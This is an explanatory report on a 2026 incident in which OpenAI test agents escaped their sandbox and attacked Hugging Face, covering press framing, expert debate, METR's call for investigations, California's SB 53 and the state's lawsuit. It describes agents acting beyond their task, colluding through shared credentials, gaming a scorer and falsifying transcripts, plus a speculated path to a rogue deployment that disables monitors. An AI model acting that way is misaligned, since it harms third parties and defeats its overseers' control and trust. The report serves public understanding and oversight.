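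OpenAI kept the original text of its announcement and added updates, so readers can see what it first claimed, but the original errors will mislead anyone who skips the updates. Hugging Face corrected the text itself, which gives new readers the corrected version but makes the changes easier to miss. Forlini wrote that Hugging Face had "quietly" made the correction about Modal.

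## How the press, researchers and authorities responded

For the first few days, reporters had few sources besides OpenAI's announcement and Hugging Face's first notice. They mostly agreed on what had happened but disagreed about whether to present it as something an AI had done or something OpenAI had allowed.

### The first headlines

Many of the first stories described an AI that had misbehaved. The headline on Fatimah's story was that the model "went rogue", and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, linked to a *New York Times* story of July 21 as another example of the word "rogue". Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, wrote that the agent "ran amok during a security test". Cameron attributed the claim that the agent went rogue to OpenAI, but none of the passages Cameron quoted from OpenAI's post contains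 that word. The Associated Press was more restrained, writing that OpenAI's technology had "acted on its own".

The Record, which covers cybersecurity, called the event a breach and compared the two companies' accounts of how the attackers got in. By July 25, Reuters was focusing mainly on OpenAI's failure to notice the attack, though it still called the agent "rogue".

Some details in the early coverage were wrong. San Francisco public broadcaster KQED reported in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that the 17,000 actions took place within "a matter of hours", but they took more than four days. It also repeated a Bloomberg report that three models had taken part, while OpenAI later counted two. Forlini wrote that Hugging Face's July 16 notice dated the incident to "earlier this week", but Hugging Face had used that phrase for when it detected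 the intrusion, which began the weekend before. In August, a briefing for California legislators still wrongly placed the test in late July. OpenAI could have prevented most of these errors by including a few dates and the number of models in its announcement.

### Did the agent go rogue?

Stokel-Walker asked several experts this question the day after the announcement. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, thought it had not. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," Woodward said, adding that the agent did it by cheating.

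Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told NPR that describing an AI agent as acting on its own shifts some of the blame away from OpenAI. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," Cools said.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, thought the word "rogue" was fair if it meant behavior far outside what OpenAI had intended, rather than malicious goals. He thought the attack on Hugging Face was clearly not an acceptable way to solve the task. Colin Shea-Blymyer, the Georgetown researcher, also stressed the loss of human direction, saying the agent showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model used for cyber operations.

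These experts disagree less than their answers suggest, because they use "rogue" differently. Nothing in the announcement supported the word in the sense of an AI rebelling against its makers, since OpenAI described models that were still pursuing the test it gave them. But the announcement directly supported it in the sense of OpenAI losing control of its models, which had left an environment built to contain them and attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack.

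In July, the best evidence for Woodward's view was OpenAI's statement that the test prompts models to use "complex attack paths". A reader could take that as permission to attack anything between the agent and the answer. METR and Redwood later weakened this argument when they reported that OpenAI had told the agents to use only the assigned flaw, and that many of them recognized that the attack was outside their task. These findings contradict Cools's claim that the system "followed specific instructions".

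Cools's point about human decisions has held up better. People at OpenAI chose to turn off the safeguards, and they restarted the tests after agents had already broken into the package proxy. Calling the agents out of control does not excuse those decisions. Hobbhahn told Stokel-Walker, "You're building the AI. You have to be able to contain it."

Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of the startup Abundant Security who previously worked on AI cybersecurity at Meta, called the kind of testing OpenAI was doing "totally normal". He said he didn't know the details of OpenAI's setup, but thought the company should probably have found a way to disconnect the test environment completely from the outside world.

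In a separate post on long-horizon models, OpenAI wrote that it had added monitoring of an agent's full sequence of actions, instead of judging each step in isolation. Stephen Casper, an assistant professor of public policy at Harvard, inferred that OpenAI had not done this before and said it should be standard. More broadly, he criticized the test as "not particularly well monitored". OpenAI later admitted that it had run the ExploitGym tests without chain-of-thought monitoring, which supports his criticism.

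### Questions for OpenAI

By July 24, former OpenAI insiders were among those asking for more information. Helen Toner, a former board member who now directs Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Forlini that OpenAI should share "far more details" so others could learn from the incident. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist at the startup Thinking Machines, asked for a detailed transcript. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research posted a list of 13 points to investigate.

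Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave reporters few answers at a round table on July 23. He said the company was "still really doing full investigation" and was examining every part of its pipeline. The next day, OpenAI promised a technical report "for everyone" once it had finished a review with outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. It gave no date for the report, which it published 33 days later.

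The table shows what became of the main questions in Forlini's article.

| Question or request | Asked by | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, in much more detail? | Toner | OpenAI's technical report and the METR and Redwood report cover most of it |
| How do AI companies use their own AI internally? | Toner | The August reports cover only OpenAI, and mainly this incident |
| Will OpenAI release a detailed transcript? | Schulman | OpenAI has published or approved only extracts |
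| Did a top-level agent know what its subagents were doing? | Schulman | The agents were separate runs, and many knew that the attack was unauthorized |
| How did the agent rationalize its behavior? | Schulman | The METR and Redwood report quotes agents that cited impossible tasks and the example of their peers |
| Did the two models collude? | Greenblatt | Agents running on both models used the same message board and shared credentials |
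| How did the exploits work? | Penligent, an AI security company | Hugging Face, JFrog and OpenAI have published many of the technical details |

Greenblatt was one of the three outside investigators and helped answer the question he had asked. OpenAI hadn't said how many agents there were, which made its announcement easy to misread. Schulman, who asked about subagents, reasonably imagined one agent directing a few helpers.

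Penligent's list made OpenAI look more secretive than it was. According to Forlini, the list included the questions of which models took part, what task they had and why they chose Hugging Face. OpenAI had answered all of these at least partly in its announcement, though some of the answers later needed correcting.

Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, told Forlini that the whole industry should prepare "for this to happen more". Within a week, Anthropic disclosed that its models had already broken into three organizations.

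### What surprised Ajeya Cotra

Ajeya Cotra of METR, another of the investigators, followed their report with a personal essay about how wrong her expectations had been. She had assumed a few agents escaped separately, or one agent had launched several others. When she read that agents were leaving notes, she thought this might be a garbled reference to the summaries agents routinely write for themselves during long tasks. She also believed the agents had attacked Hugging Face for the answer key.

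The investigators' findings contradicted what Cotra had concluded from OpenAI's announcement. Cotra was also surprised by how readily agents gave up their own chances in order to help the group. The investigators didn't discover that the agents had tried to falsify their transcripts until the second-to-last day of the investigation. If someone with Cotra's background could misjudge the incident this badly, most other readers of the announcement had little chance of understanding it.

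Much more controversially, she concluded that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier. The earlier cases typically involved a single agent that edited a test or opened a file of answers, while this incident involved more than a thousand agents working on shared projects that outlasted any single agent's run.

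In an explanation added on August 30, Cotra said she expects that within about six months, agents will be able to set up a "rogue deployment", meaning copies of a model that keep running inside an AI company outside the company's control. Those agents might then disable the systems meant to find them and recruit newer models as the company builds them. If the company kept handing more of its work to AI, the agents could eventually control the company. Her six-month estimate applies only to the ability to set up a rogue deployment.

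The comparison with earlier cheating is well supported, but the 50% figure is an impression, since nobody has a way to measure how close an AI takeover is. Her forecast also extrapolates from one unusual test, in which agents had very large budgets, many impossible tasks and little monitoring, all of which OpenAI can change.

The main uncertainty is whether future agents would have a reason to hide from people. In July, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and Cotra acknowledges that they weren't trying very hard to be sneaky. She argues that they could easily have used the same techniques on human investigators, and the falsified entries in the investigators' transcripts support this. This is good evidence of what agents can do, but weaker evidence that they will want to keep a hidden deployment running after a task ends.

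She also warned that the next incident might be harder to see, because agents could cover their tracks better or companies could play down what they find. The second possibility is already a concern, since the investigators had access only with OpenAI's consent.

### METR's call for root-cause investigations

About a week after the announcement, METR proposed that AI companies systematically log cases of agent misbehavior and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely.

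METR wants investigators to establish what the agents did, how their reasoning developed, and whether they would have gone further under other circumstances. It also wants them to find the cause by looking for the training runs that rewarded the behavior and checking whether it appeared suddenly, and to judge whether the company's planned fixes would work.

METR suggested that investigators study the cause by using an AI classifier to find and count similar incidents in the training data. They could also run ablation tests, in which they train a model without part of the data and check whether its behavior changes. Ablation gives stronger evidence of a cause than counting, but it takes a lot of computing for a large model because it requires repeating some of the training. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower investigations could establish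 basic facts sooner.

In May, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report* with the cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These incidents are a good argument for keeping systematic records, since companies were seeing similar behavior before anyone outside the industry was harmed.

For this incident, the root-cause part of METR's proposal remains largely undone, because the August investigation excluded how the behavior arose in training.

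### Old techniques, new speed

A more skeptical view is that the agents did little that a good human hacker couldn't do. The California State Assembly's briefing *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes a Politico article on Hugging Face's technical timeline. Politico reported that the techniques were "not beyond the reach of most skilled hackers" but that the models found weaknesses much faster than any human. Similarly, Woodward told Stokel-Walker that what stood out to him was how the agent combined several vulnerabilities and kept going into a live system.

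The speed is also part of an older trend. At the August 10 hearing for which the Assembly prepared its briefing, Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, cited figures from the security firm Mandiant showing that the average time attackers took to start exploiting a newly discovered flaw fell from about two months in 2018 to about five days by 2023. "AI did not start this trend," she said, adding that AI will now accelerate it (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

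The skeptical view fits the first steps at Hugging Face better than the escape from OpenAI, where the agents found several previously unknown flaws in widely used commercial software. It also leaves out the fact that the agents chose whom to attack, a decision a human hacker normally makes.

OpenAI was not entirely consistent on this last point. John Lindsay, who works on security policy at the company, told legislators at the same hearing that the abilities of today's agents don't mean that a model "independently chooses a target". He was speaking about agents in general, but three weeks earlier OpenAI had announced that its models worked out for themselves that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and then broke in.

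### State officials and Congress

KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, to imagine that a foreign state had deliberately carried out the same intrusion. Chaudhry said people would probably call it "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage" and that it could lead to an indictment or sanctions. The comparison shows how serious the intrusion was, but officials in the United States had to decide what to do about a company whose software had attacked another company by accident.

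State attorneys general acted first. On August 4, the Iowa Attorney General sent OpenAI a letter on behalf of a coalition of states, citing reports by Reuters and Tom's Hardware. The coalition argued that OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products" posed an imminent risk of substantial harm, according to a press release (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* put the number of states in the coalition at 15. It also misleadingly states that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI was testing the model internally and never released it.

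The Alabama Attorney General (2026), a member of the coalition, went further on August 24 by announcing a subpoena, which, unlike a letter, creates a legal duty to respond. He accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards", which is too strong, given the alerts that OpenAI's security tools had raised. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) noted that OpenAI had said the week before that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

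Members of Congress also asked for records, but "to little avail", Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported on September 9. Days later, ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported that senators from both parties had sent OpenAI separate demands for information.

### Did California law require a report?

OpenAI has its headquarters in California, where SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, took effect on January 1, 2026. The law requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

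The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The table compares them with what is publicly known about the attack.

| Incident that a developer must report | Did the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury | No known death or injury |
| Harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No known harm on this scale |
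| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but there is no known death or injury |
| A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The legislature's definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control, but the known damage from this attack was far below the threshold.

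Public discussion has focused less on deception, the one category that requires no actual harm. The Assembly's briefing mentions only death, injury and damage above $1 billion. The law excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, not to find out whether models would deceive the company.

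OpenAI arguably should have reported the agents' falsified records, since the agents were looking for ways to defeat its scoring.

There are also good arguments against it. The known alterations were small tests, and OpenAI reported no effect on the logs its monitors receive. A court would have to decide whether the behavior showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the law does not define further. The duty covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. OpenAI described the internal research model as comparable in scale to Sol, which doesn't settle whether it exceeds that threshold.

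On the public evidence, the law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, but it may have required OpenAI to report the deception. Snow's testimony does not settle whether the deception had to be reported, because he testified 16 days before the investigators published their findings about falsified records.

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed a report anyway. Developers submit reports through a confidential portal, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and the law exempts the reports from public records requests. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED, but that does not necessarily mean it filed a report. Starting in 2027, the office must give the legislature an annual summary of the incidents it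 has reviewed. The summary may not reveal whether OpenAI filed, because the information must be "anonymized and aggregated", according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law.

The incident led OpenAI and others to call for a stronger law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, pointed out that OpenAI had opposed the law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, also linked the request to the Hugging Face attack.

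State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits of safety practices, which SB 53 does not. Audits might have found the weak monitoring of OpenAI's tests, but this is hard to know because the agents' behavior developed within a few months. The Office of Emergency Services defended SB 53's narrower scope, telling Mission Local that the law is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

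### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena on September 30, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16.

The title page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A public nuisance interferes with rights that a community shares. These older laws let Bonta challenge OpenAI's conduct without proving that the attack was a critical safety incident.

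Bonta makes three main allegations in the complaint's introduction:

- **Unsafe testing.** OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.
- **Misleading statements.** OpenAI assured customers and the public that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them well, when its safeguards were insufficient.
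- **Obstruction.** OpenAI responded to subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

Bonta returned to the dispute over the word "rogue", writing that press coverage and OpenAI's "self-serving statements" had evoked "science fiction fantasies" about AI systems. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". That is persuasive for the escape, because agents had broken into the same proxy weeks earlier. It is less clear that OpenAI could have foreseen hundreds of agents joining an attack on another company. But Bonta may not need to show that, because the June and July warnings were reason enough to stop the tests, whatever the agents might do next.

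The complaint also contradicts the announcement on who discovered the intrusion. Bonta wrote that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. That version is more accurate than OpenAI's July statement that its security team found the activity "internally", but it still oversimplifies, because OpenAI contacted Hugging Face first. OpenAI also knew by July 5 that agents had taken over its proxy, which may hurt its defense more than the delay in July.

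According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The gap supports Bonta's complaint about transparency, but the total alone doesn't show how serious the undisclosed incidents were. Bonta alleges that incidents discovered later included attacks on databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases holding sensitive health information.

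Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The state is also seeking restitution and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. A different count could produce a much larger sum, but an order changing how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company. The California Attorney General's office argued in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

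OpenAI responded that Bonta was singling it out. Drew Pusateri, a company spokesperson, said every major AI lab had identified the same challenge (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri described OpenAI's technical and independent reports as part of an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misaligned models, and said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

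Anthropic's disclosures support the claim that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, but they don't rebut the allegation that OpenAI ignored its own warnings. Pusateri's description of constructive engagement conflicts directly with Bonta's account of the subpoenas, and outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what OpenAI handed over.

Bonta repeated the accusations in a newsletter on November 22, writing that "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The state had sued less than a week earlier and had not yet proved any of its allegations in court.
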